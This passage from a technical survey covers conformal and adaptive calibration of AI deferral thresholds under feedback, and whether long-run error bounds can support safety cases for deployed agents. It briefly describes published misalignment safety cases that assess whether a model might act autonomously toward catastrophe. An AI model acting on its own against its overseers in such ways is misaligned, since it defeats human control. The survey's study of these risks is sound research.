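A negative product makes the threshold alternate between too high and too low. The product is positive if, for example, a stricter threshold drives away users with routine requests, which raises the share of hard requests and leads to an even stricter threshold. If the product is above 1, the threshold keeps moving in one direction, perhaps until the system defers nearly everything.

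Moving only halfway to the recalibrated threshold stops the oscillation in the table. With b = 1, the monthly factor becomes (1 − 1.25)/2, or −0.125. ACI's small steps damp oscillation in a similar way, and its long-run guarantee holds even if users react to the threshold. Damping cannot stop a deviation that keeps growing in one direction, because if the product is +1.25, half steps still multiply the deviation by 1.125.

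Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar condition for models that are repeatedly retrained on the data they induce. Retraining converges to a performatively stable model, one that is optimal for the data it induces, if the product of two factors is below 1. The first factor measures how far the data move when the model changes, and the second limits how far the best model moves when the data change. Some environments have no stable model. For example, if the outcome is always 0 when the predicted value is at least one half and always 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

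### Performative Risk Control

Convergence alone does not protect the users who receive wrong answers on the way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, approach the final threshold from the cautious side and limit the error rate at every step. The loss must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious, as in conformal risk control. The procedure is:

1. Start with a threshold at which the loss is zero, for example one that sends every case to a human.
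2. Collect n labelled cases under the current threshold.
3. For each less cautious threshold, compute the average loss on those cases. Add a margin for sampling error and a guard of τ times the distance from the current threshold.
4. Move to the least cautious threshold at which this sum is at most α.
5. Repeat until the steps become smaller than a set minimum.

Li and colleagues assume that moving the threshold in use by some distance shifts the distribution of losses, measured at any one fixed threshold, by at most γ times that distance. If τ is at least γ, the guard covers the whole increase in risk that this shift can cause.

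In the oscillating example with b = 1, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the hard share by at most 0.01 and the error rate at any fixed threshold by at most 0.005, so a guard of τ = 0.5 is enough. With unlimited data, the procedure starts at 0 and moves to 0.20, 0.36, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.49, approaching 0.5 without overshooting.

With finite data, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every threshold the procedure uses has an expected loss of at most α on the data it induces. If the procedure moves from its initial threshold, the final threshold's loss is also at least α minus a tolerance that the user chooses, so the threshold is not too conservative. If n is too small for that tolerance, the procedure stays at the initial threshold.

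The experiments used credit records, with roughly equal numbers of good and bad borrowers. The system either approved an application automatically or passed it to a human. The loss counted automatic approvals of applicants who later fell seriously behind on payments, as a share of all applications. In the simulation, applicants lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 when that was enough to win approval. With α = 0.3 and 2,000 cases per round, the procedure kept the risk within the limit for every guard at or above γ, which was at most 1.38. Guards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 also kept the risk within the limit, which suggests that the bound of 1.38 was conservative.

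A second experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses. It needed 10,000 cases per round because only 6.4% of applicants in the unbalanced data fell seriously behind.

Li and colleagues got 1.38 by multiplying the share of bad borrowers, 0.432, by the highest density of their predicted risks, 3.20. This formula works because the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants react. A real bank could measure both numbers and still not know γ. The experiment also assumes that every case has a label, but a real bank has no labels for the applicants it rejects.

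Robotics researchers use the same kind of safeguard. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start from a safety distance known to be large enough, record how pedestrians behave, and recalibrate. They then enlarge the result by the furthest a pedestrian's path could shift in response to the car's new plan. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this to teams of robots, whose errors depend on one another. It treats each whole mission as one calibration case, so the robots within a mission need not be independent. Both methods use a model of the motion to derive the limit they need on how strongly the surroundings can react.

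### Conformal prediction at equilibrium

A method can instead aim for coverage at the point where retraining settles. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study how much data this requires. Their sensitivity L is the largest ratio of the total variation distance between the data distributions that two predictors induce to the distance between the predictors themselves.

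If L is below 1, the feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the probability of an outcome is a + Lθ, where θ is the predicted probability. The prediction is stable when θ = a/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, raising a from 0.05 to 0.06 moves the stable prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, so an error of one percentage point becomes ten. To keep the final error fixed, the operator has to estimate a more precisely by a factor of 1/(1 − L), which takes 1/(1 − L)² times as many cases. Mahrous and Di Pietro call 1/(1 − L)² the price of performativity, which is 4 for L = 0.5, about 11 for L = 0.7 and 100 for L = 0.9.

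If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage at equilibrium with informative sets in every environment. The proof uses two environments, each with the same two possible answers. The true probability of the first answer is always slightly above the prediction in one environment and slightly below it in the other. Retraining therefore moves the prediction to nearly 1 in the first environment and nearly 0 in the second, so the correct prediction sets are opposites. But the environments differ so little at any one prediction that n cases are not enough to tell them apart. This is a worst-case result, and a particular environment with strong feedback may still be manageable.

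L also depends on the units used to measure distances between predictors. Doubling all these distances halves L, although the feedback is the same. The limit of 1 has a clear meaning in the proof, where predictions and outcomes are both probabilities. For other models, the faster of the paper's two algorithms requires L times a property of the loss function to be below 1. Perdomo and colleagues' condition uses the same kind of product.

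In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, bringing coverage within two percentage points of the target took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases. This is about 200 cases without feedback (L = 0) and 1,290 at L = 0.7, or about six times as many. Without the constant 97, the ratio would be about 11. On credit data with simulated manipulation, the coverage of intervals calibrated on historical records fell far below 90% as the manipulation grew stronger. Retraining and then recalibrating kept coverage close to 90%, but with wider intervals.

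An operator can avoid this penalty by deploying a predictor, collecting new calibration cases under it and then leaving it unchanged. Split conformal prediction then gives the usual coverage on data from that deployment for any L. The first step of Mahrous and Di Pietro's transfer theorem relies on this. The penalty arises only because they require coverage at an equilibrium the operator has not exactly reached.

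In their model, the data depend on the predictor but not on the conformal threshold, which is a more serious limitation for deferral. If users respond to how often the system defers, the final calibration changes the requests again, and the theorem does not account for that change. Performative Risk Control accounts for it by letting the data depend on the threshold.

Performative Risk Control limits an expected loss at each step. Mahrous and Di Pietro object that this does not in general imply that a prediction set contains the true answer. They are right for a loss such as wrongly approved loans, but Li and colleagues also allow prediction sets. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, an expected loss of at most α is the same as coverage of at least 1 − α. Their theorem requires a continuous loss, so the jump from 0 to 1 needs smoothing, as in their credit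 experiment. For a system that defers, limiting wrong answers directly may be more useful than guaranteeing coverage, though neither method controls selective risk.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that when predictions influence outcomes but not inputs, one can find predicted probabilities that match the observed frequencies in many groups at once, however abruptly people react. This seems to contradict the impossibility result. Mahrous and Di Pietro reply that accurate probabilities do not always allow small prediction sets. A forecast of 50% may be perfectly calibrated, but a set with 90% coverage must then include both outcomes. Perdomo also shows that a predictor that matches the observed frequencies in this way can have the highest possible loss.

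### Conformal Policy Control

An agent can calculate how a change of policy alters its own actions, whereas a bank must guess how applicants will react. *Conformal Policy Control* uses this calculation to set how far an agent may depart from a policy already known to be safe.

The method divides the probability that a new, optimised policy gives an action by the probability that the safe policy gives it. It caps this likelihood ratio at a bound β and rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

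Suppose an agent can either ask the user for confirmation, after which 2% of its actions are harmful, or act at once, after which 30% are. The safe policy acts at once in 10% of cases and has a 4.8% rate of harm. The new policy acts at once in 80% of cases and has a 24.4% rate of harm, which is above the limit of 10%. With β = 0.8, the capped values are 0.2 for asking and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for acting at once. After rescaling, the agent acts at once in 0.08/0.28, or 29%, of cases, and its rate of harm is exactly 10%. To get this mix, the agent draws actions from the new policy, accepts every draw that asks for confirmation and one in ten of those that act at once, and draws again after a rejection.

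The agent does not know the 2% and 30% in advance, but it can estimate the rate of harm for each β from logs of the safe policy. Each logged case is weighted by a likelihood ratio, as in weighted conformal prediction, but no classifier is needed to estimate the ratio. At β = 0.8, logged cases in which the agent acted at once have a weight of 2.86, and the others have a weight of 0.79. The calibration starts with a small β and raises it until the weighted loss, plus an allowance for the worst possible new case, would exceed α.

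The guarantee is weaker than a bound of α. For losses between 0 and 1 and α up to one half, the expected loss is at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced by another. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The bound also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation after several rounds of policy updates, so the researchers approximated the earlier policies by a single mixture.

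The method was tested on two tasks in which an agent chooses its own data. In the first, the agent selected training examples for three regression problems and had to keep the share that broke a constraint below 20%. It met this limit while its prediction error fell. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of a protein design problem. Without a limit on the infeasible share, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, because the model wasted fewer trials. Such limits make sense for simulated trials that use few resources, but they are far looser than an operator would accept for harmful actions.

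A third experiment removed doubtful claims from medical answers and kept the share of false claims among the remaining ones at or below the target. Because the policy did not change, the experiment tested only the paper's extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise or fall as the system becomes more cautious.

The guarantee requires that the policy not change which situations the agent meets, though it may change what the agent does in them. Suppose users notice that the agent now often acts at once and give it riskier tasks, so that acting at once causes harm in 50% of cases instead of 30%. The likelihood ratios for its actions are still exact, but the overall rate of harm rises from 10% to 15.7%.

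When an agent's actions affect its next inputs, treating a whole task as one case can help. The environment responds to a given action in the same way under the old and new policies, so its responses cancel out of the likelihood ratio, leaving the product of the ratios for the individual actions. But this product can grow quickly. If the new policy makes each of 50 actions 10% more likely, the ratio for the task is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a few logged tasks dominate the estimate.

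### Which assumptions an operator can check

| Assumption | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The starting policy is safe | Defer everything at first, or grade a random sample of the old policy's actions | Rare failures |
| Requests react only mildly to the threshold | Assign users at random to different thresholds and compare | Sharp reactions between the tested thresholds |
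| The same threshold always brings the same requests | Return to an earlier threshold and compare | Habits that change slowly |
| The agent's action probabilities are exact | Recompute them for logged actions with the deployed configuration | Changes by a vendor that hides the probabilities |
| Contexts do not depend on the policy | Assign users at random to the old or new policy and compare their tasks | Reactions that begin after the trial |

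Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating the sensitivity from pilot deployments, and making decisions depend less on the predictor if the sensitivity is 1 or more. Such pilots need many cases. In the support example with b = 1, the operator might try thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 on 1,000 requests each. The expected hard shares are 35% and 45%, and the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 0.57 to 1.43. The loop is stable when b is below 0.8, which falls inside this interval, so the operator cannot tell whether the threshold will settle. With 10,000 requests each, the interval is about 0.86 to 1.14, which lies entirely above 0.8, so the operator can predict the oscillation.

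A pilot also estimates the average slope between the thresholds it tries, while both kinds of guarantee require an upper limit on the slope everywhere. The γ of Performative Risk Control is easier to study than L because it concerns the distribution of a single number, the loss, rather than of whole requests and answers. But measuring losses requires grading answers, which includes auditing those the system gave without review.

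Small pilots may understate how much users change what they submit if users influence one another. If 5% of users get a more permissive system, few others will hear that it now accepts harder tasks, but everyone may hear after a full rollout. The operator can reduce this risk by randomising whole companies or regions instead of individual users, and by raising the threshold in small steps, pausing after each.

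## Whether long-run error guarantees can support safety claims about deployed agents

An operator who has calibrated an agent must still decide whether to deploy it, and may have to defend that decision to a regulator or a customer. Safety engineers defend such decisions with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

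ACI seems to offer strong evidence for such a case, because its long-run limit on errors holds in any environment. But "in the long run, at most a share α of the agent's decisions are wrong" does not imply "the agent is safe enough to deploy". That step needs six more premises:

1. The errors that the method counts are the harms that matter.
2. Errors can be averaged, so it does not matter when they occur or which cases they affect.
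3. The deployment is long enough for the bound to be informative.
4. Someone reports every outcome truthfully and promptly.
5. The agent can always defer.
6. Each error is survivable.

### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose two agents each process 200 refunds a day for 50 days, and each gets 100 of the 10,000 wrong. The first agent makes its errors at random times, about two a day. The second makes no errors until the last afternoon, when it gets all 100 refunds wrong.

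ACI with a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005 permits both agents. By the last afternoon, 9,900 successes have raised the second agent's level from 0.01 to 0.505, which allows up to 103 errors in a row. A hard quota of one error per 100 decisions also permits both agents. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such systems by the probability of a failure and the probability that another failure follows directly. The probability of a failure is 1% for both agents, but the probability that another follows directly is about 1% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

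Which agent does more damage depends on how harm builds up. If staff can reverse ten wrong refunds a day before the money leaves the bank, the first agent does almost no damage, while 90 of the second agent's errors go through. But if a single error forces the company to audit the whole day's refunds, the first agent causes about 43 audits and the second only one.

Clustered errors are a realistic danger when a company runs many copies of one model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents with the same base model or context may fail together, so that a shared error looks like a confident consensus.

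The operator can limit such clusters by capping ACI's level at its starting value. On the last afternoon, the second agent would then make three wrong refunds and hand the other 97 to staff. The cap works only if staff report each error before the next refund. If they check the books only in the evening, all 100 wrong refunds will already have gone out. Incomplete reports also weaken the guarantee. If staff notice only half of the errors, the true error rate can be 2%.

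### The case for an average

For errors like wrong refunds, the long-run guarantee is a good safety argument. ACI with the settings above allows at most 102 errors in 10,000 decisions. If each wrong refund costs at most $50, the company can lose at most $5,100, even if a vendor replaces the model or fraudsters choose the requests.

This argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely those events are, but other statistical arguments do. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that when a system has rarely or never failed, a Bayesian estimate of its failure rate depends heavily on the assumed prior.

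The guarantee is also easy to audit. An auditor can calculate the error count from ACI's current level, compare that count with the log, and then check a sample of the logged outcomes.

*Conformal Policy Control* also argues that conformal methods are good practice because they make the operator state an acceptable level of risk in advance. Certification in aviation and pharmaceuticals starts from such a level, whereas developers often deploy a system and patch it after something goes wrong. ACI only partly follows the certification model, since it finds the right threshold by making errors.

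Long-run error guarantees give weaker support to safety claims when the errors harm different people. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) proposes ACoFi, a filtering method that overrides a robot's risky actions. The paper defends a guarantee over the whole deployment by arguing that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. A company that pays for all the damage can accept this, but someone the robot injures during an early task doesn't benefit from its later caution.

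### When the counted error is not the harm

A long-run limit on ACoFi's error scores can hold even if the agent keeps colliding with obstacles, because ACoFi scores its safety estimate against a target that it computes with the same learned model. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested ACoFi on a simulated car that enters a slippery patch and suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The estimate and the target were wrong in the same way, so the score stayed at zero for several steps, the threshold did not tighten, and the car hit an obstacle.

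For agents that work in many steps, a long-run guarantee may limit the error rate per step, while the safety claim is about whole tasks. If 1% of steps are wrong and each task has 50 steps, the share of tasks with at least one error can be from 1% to 50%, and is 39% if errors are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that applying split conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole task.

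A low average error rate can also hide frequent errors on dangerous actions. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) calls average guarantees "dangerously misleading" for this reason, and gives the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but not when it chooses surgery. If 100 of the refund agent's 10,000 actions are account closures, it can get every closure wrong and still have a 1% error rate. As with routine and rare cases, a separate error limit for each type of action prevents this.

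### Cost-aware ACI

Standard ACI reacts in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". Their controller predicts whether an action will keep a machine within its safety limits, and ACI sets the margin for prediction errors. They replace err(t) in the update with

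err(t) × (1 + β × cost),

where the cost is 0 if the machine stayed within its limits and at most 1 if it did not. With α = 0.1, a step size of 0.005 and β = 9, a harmless error lowers the level by 0.0045 and the worst possible violation lowers it by 0.0495, as much as 11 harmless errors.

Wu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the frequency of violations is at most α and their severity, averaged over all steps, is at most α/β. In this example, worst-case violations can make up only about 1% of steps, instead of 10% with standard ACI. This limit is still an average and permits about 100 such violations in 10,000 steps. The method also receives information about a violation's severity only after the violation has happened.

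The experiments used four simulated control problems. On MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, standard ACI broke the safety limit in 6.0% of steps at α = 0.1, and the cost-aware version broke it in 1.5%. With a stricter target of α = 0.01, standard ACI broke the limit in only 0.9% of steps, with a lower average cost and a slightly better task score than the cost-aware version at α = 0.1. On this problem at least, the cost-aware version's improvement may come from extra caution rather than from weighing severity.

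### Short deployments and late interventions

Cao and Bansal's filter avoids ACoFi's blind spot by comparing predictions with observations. A robot's learned world model predicts the state that will follow an action, and the cameras then record what happened. ACI uses the recent gaps between prediction and observation to set a radius around the next prediction. The filter evaluates the proposed action by the worst state within that radius and switches to a safe policy if that state looks too dangerous. In the car simulation, the gap grew sharply as soon as the car reached the slippery patch, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle.

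Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a limit set from earlier runs. Under their theorem, the share of steps at which the gap exceeds the radius is at most α, plus an allowance for this cap, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. In their test on a real robot arm, α was 20%, the allowance was 25% and the last term was 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run at 15 decisions per second, the bound is 56%, and it holds with only 75% probability. ACI's bound of 181/T for a 10% target is similarly uninformative over a few hundred decisions.

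Cao and Bansal say the method gives no formal safety guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In 480 hardware runs, the arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best alternative.

The runs also show that a system that can stop may still stop too late. In a simulated task where the arm had to avoid knocking over a vase, a filter without adaptation intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. Wu and colleagues assume that a safe action, such as emergency braking or hovering, always exists. A software agent may have no equivalent. If it has deleted half of a customer's old records before copying them, stopping leaves the customer with an incomplete database. The operator can let the agent hand over control only at points where stopping is safe, and treat all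 its actions between two such points as a single decision.

### Sixteen transfers to a new dataset

ACI limits errors among all cases, not selective risk. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested whether calibration could keep selective risk at 10% after a change of dataset. Kotte switched language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from tagging names in news articles to tagging them in social media posts or Wikipedia, or from answering trivia questions to answering Google queries. Thresholds calibrated on the old dataset missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. ACI also missed it in 14 runs, with all seven step sizes.

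The target was very demanding, since the models' average error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%. If 40% of answers are wrong, even a perfect confidence score has to withhold a third of all answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%. In general, the share withheld must be at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α),

where μ is the error rate without deferral. At μ = 84%, this is 82%.

The paper's results are not a fair test of adaptive conformal inference (ACI), because the update rule in the paper has the wrong sign. The system answers when its confidence is at least the threshold λ, so λ should rise after an error, but the rule lowers it. The results are consistent with this mistake, since the smallest model withheld only 1% of its answers on about 1,300 social media posts despite an average error of 53%. With the correct sign and the option to withhold every answer, ACI would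 have kept the average error over all posts to at most about 18%.

A correct version would probably still have missed the target, because it would have limited errors only as a share of all inputs, including deferred ones. The results for fixed thresholds also need a caveat, because in Kotte's main experiments no threshold for either kind of task passed certification at 10%, even without a change of dataset.

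Kotte also tested a monitor that releases only answers above a confidence threshold. The threshold's past average error, plus a statistical margin, must be within the target. The monitor had no violations in 16 runs (reported as "0/16") because it withheld essentially every answer in all of them.

The paper calls the monitor useful because it released 65% to 97% of answers in other tests. But the 97% comes from a test where the model's average error was about 26% and the target was 40%, so the model would have met the target without a monitor. A more informative test used an 8-billion-parameter model with an average error of 44%. The monitor released 56% of that model's answers and kept the error at or below 40%.

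Kotte proves that if a system sees outcomes only for released answers, no method can guarantee a limit on selective risk at every moment under arbitrary shift. The obstacle, as with a hard quota on selective risk, is that the first released answer may be wrong. Kotte presents full feedback as the solution, but it does not remove this obstacle, because the outcomes of withheld answers do not determine whether the next answer is correct. The monitor's theorem instead bounds the average expected error of all answers above a threshold, including those the monitor withheld.

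### Conformal Selective Acting

A guarantee on selective risk at every moment therefore has to limit the shift or leave room for early errors. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose a method of the same name (CSA) that does both. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of an assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations. They reject long-run averages here because a good average later cannot undo an earlier incident. They want an anytime-valid guarantee, which holds at all times at once, like a confidence sequence.

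CSA works as follows:

1. Open a betting account for each of 15 confidence thresholds and bet that the threshold is safe.
2. After each answer that meets a threshold, whether released or not, increase its account if the answer passed the check and reduce it if it failed.
3. Certify a threshold while its account is above a level that an unsafe threshold would be unlikely ever to reach.
4. Use the most permissive certified threshold, and withhold every answer if there is none.

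Under the paper's betting rule, with a 5% tolerance for false certification, certifying a threshold takes at least about 100 passes in a row for a target of 20% and about 2,240 for a target of 5%. The hospital would have to withhold all those answers before the threshold could be certified.

Past successes can also protect a bad threshold, as they do in ACI. After another 1,000 passes, the threshold loses its certificate only after more than 50 failures in a row. A variant discards old evidence at fixed intervals. The theorem accounts for this delay by adding two terms to its bound of α on selective risk: an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of released answers. The paper does not give the margin's constants. If the main one were 1, the margin would be about seven percentage points after 1,000 answers and one point after about 55,000.

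The hospital may not need CSA if the automatic check runs before an answer goes out, because the software can then block every answer that fails. CSA is useful when the result of the check arrives after the decision to release. Either way, the guarantee covers only what the check can detect, as Khosravi and Huo acknowledge.

In experiments, CSA never exceeded its limit in 480 streams from eight benchmarks, at targets between 5% and 30%. In five more tests, the model kept training between rounds, with targets from 15% to 40%. CSA again had no violations and released at least half of the answers. But the 20 repetitions of each test reshuffled the same recorded answers, which removes much of the drift the test was meant to include.

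A third experiment arranged questions in 16 adversarial orders. CSA never exceeded the limit, while ACI exceeded it in 15 orders, which is unsurprising because ACI does not control selective risk. But CSA released nothing in nine orders, so the abstract's statement that CSA never refuses "on every cell" is wrong for this experiment.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Suppose each error has a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm, independently of the others. An agent that makes 100 errors then has a 63% chance of causing such harm at least once, even though its error rate is exactly on target.

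A stricter target does not make ACI suitable for such errors. With a target of one in a million and a step size of 0.005, an agent using ACI could still act wrongly on its first decision. It would then defer for about a million decisions, but only after the harm had occurred.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the average with the product of each decision's probability of avoiding catastrophe. If that probability is always 99.99%, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), stresses that the total risk must go to zero, not just the average. If each of T decisions carries a risk of 1/√T, for example, the average risk falls as T grows, but the expected number of catastrophes, √T, rises.

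Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a human mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. In the follow-up, the agent does this by acting alone only in situations close to ones it has already asked about. Conformal methods serve a similar purpose when they return the full set of possible outputs for an unfamiliar input.

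A defender of ACI can reply that the operator should count near misses, which are frequent and survivable, and keep their rate low. Robot filters do this when they count violations of a safety margin. The safety case then needs separate evidence that fewer near misses mean fewer catastrophes, and ACoFi's failure on the slippery patch shows how a low rate of near misses can fail to prevent catastrophes.

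### Statistical evidence in published safety cases

AI developers often publish safety claims about something other than an error rate. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a pilot report in which the AI company Anthropic examined nine representative ways its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe. In a similar report in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed no significant risk of acting on its own in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A low error rate would not establish this, because the few errors might include a harmful action.

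The research organisation METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several subclaims weak (METR, 2026). It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

A record of failure-free use is statistical evidence, but it supports only a modest claim. After n independent uses without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/n, if conditions stay the same and someone would have noticed any failure. Showing with the same confidence that the probability is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free uses. The same problem arises with autonomous vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work on cases where road testing cannot feasibly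 demonstrate the required reliability. It also describes staged deployment, in which evidence from a limited period of safe operation justifies the next period.

That field often uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate, and the method takes the least favourable prior distribution that fits them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this to a vehicle that has driven safely in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. The assessor must state how confident they are that the new seasons are at least as safe as the old ones.

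Frequentist bounds avoid priors but can require far more data than necessary. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification procedure for AI regulation based on Hoeffding's inequality, and notes that the procedure may reject systems that are safe enough. Certifying a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million tests without a failure using Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 3,000 using the exact binomial calculation. Regulators would also have to accept the remaining 5% chance that the certificate is wrong.

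ACI has one clear advantage over such certificates, which is that its limit on errors still applies after the model is updated. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that vendors may update a model without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one the safety case describes. A one-time test provides little evidence about the updated model.

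The six premises still need their own support. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found that reaching 95% overall confidence in a safety case fragment with only seven components required 99.3% confidence in each. By the same arithmetic, an assessor who treats the six premises as independent and is 95% confident in each is only 74% confident that all of them hold.

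### What each guarantee lets an operator claim

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weaker claim with an explicit probability may deserve more confidence than an unqualified claim of safety. The claims in the table follow that advice, with a 1% target and a step size of 0.005 for ACI. None of them states that the agent is safe. To claim safety, the operator must also show that the stated number of errors would be acceptable, for example because each error is a refund that costs at most $50.

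| Guarantee | Claim it would justify |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | "If new requests resemble our calibration data, the chance that the agent acts wrongly on the next one is at most 1%, averaged over possible calibration sets." |
| Learn-then-Test | "We are 95% confident that at most 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, as long as requests resemble our calibration data." |
| ACI | "After any number of requests T, the agent will have made at most 0.01T + 3 errors, provided that staff report each error before the next request and can take over any request." |
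| ACI with the level capped at 1% | "Under the same conditions, that limit applies to every period of T requests, and the agent never makes more than three errors in a row." |
| Hard quota | "Under the same conditions, errors never exceed 1% of the requests received so far." |
| Cost-aware ACI | "In the long run, the average cost of violations is at most α/β per step, provided that a safe action is always available and no violation costs more than 1." |
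| Confidence sequence | "We are 95% confident that the agent's average error rate has stayed within the limits we published at every point since deployment." |
| Conformal Selective Acting | "We are 90% confident that the share of released answers that fail our check has never exceeded 5% plus the stated margin, provided that drift stays within the stated allowance." |
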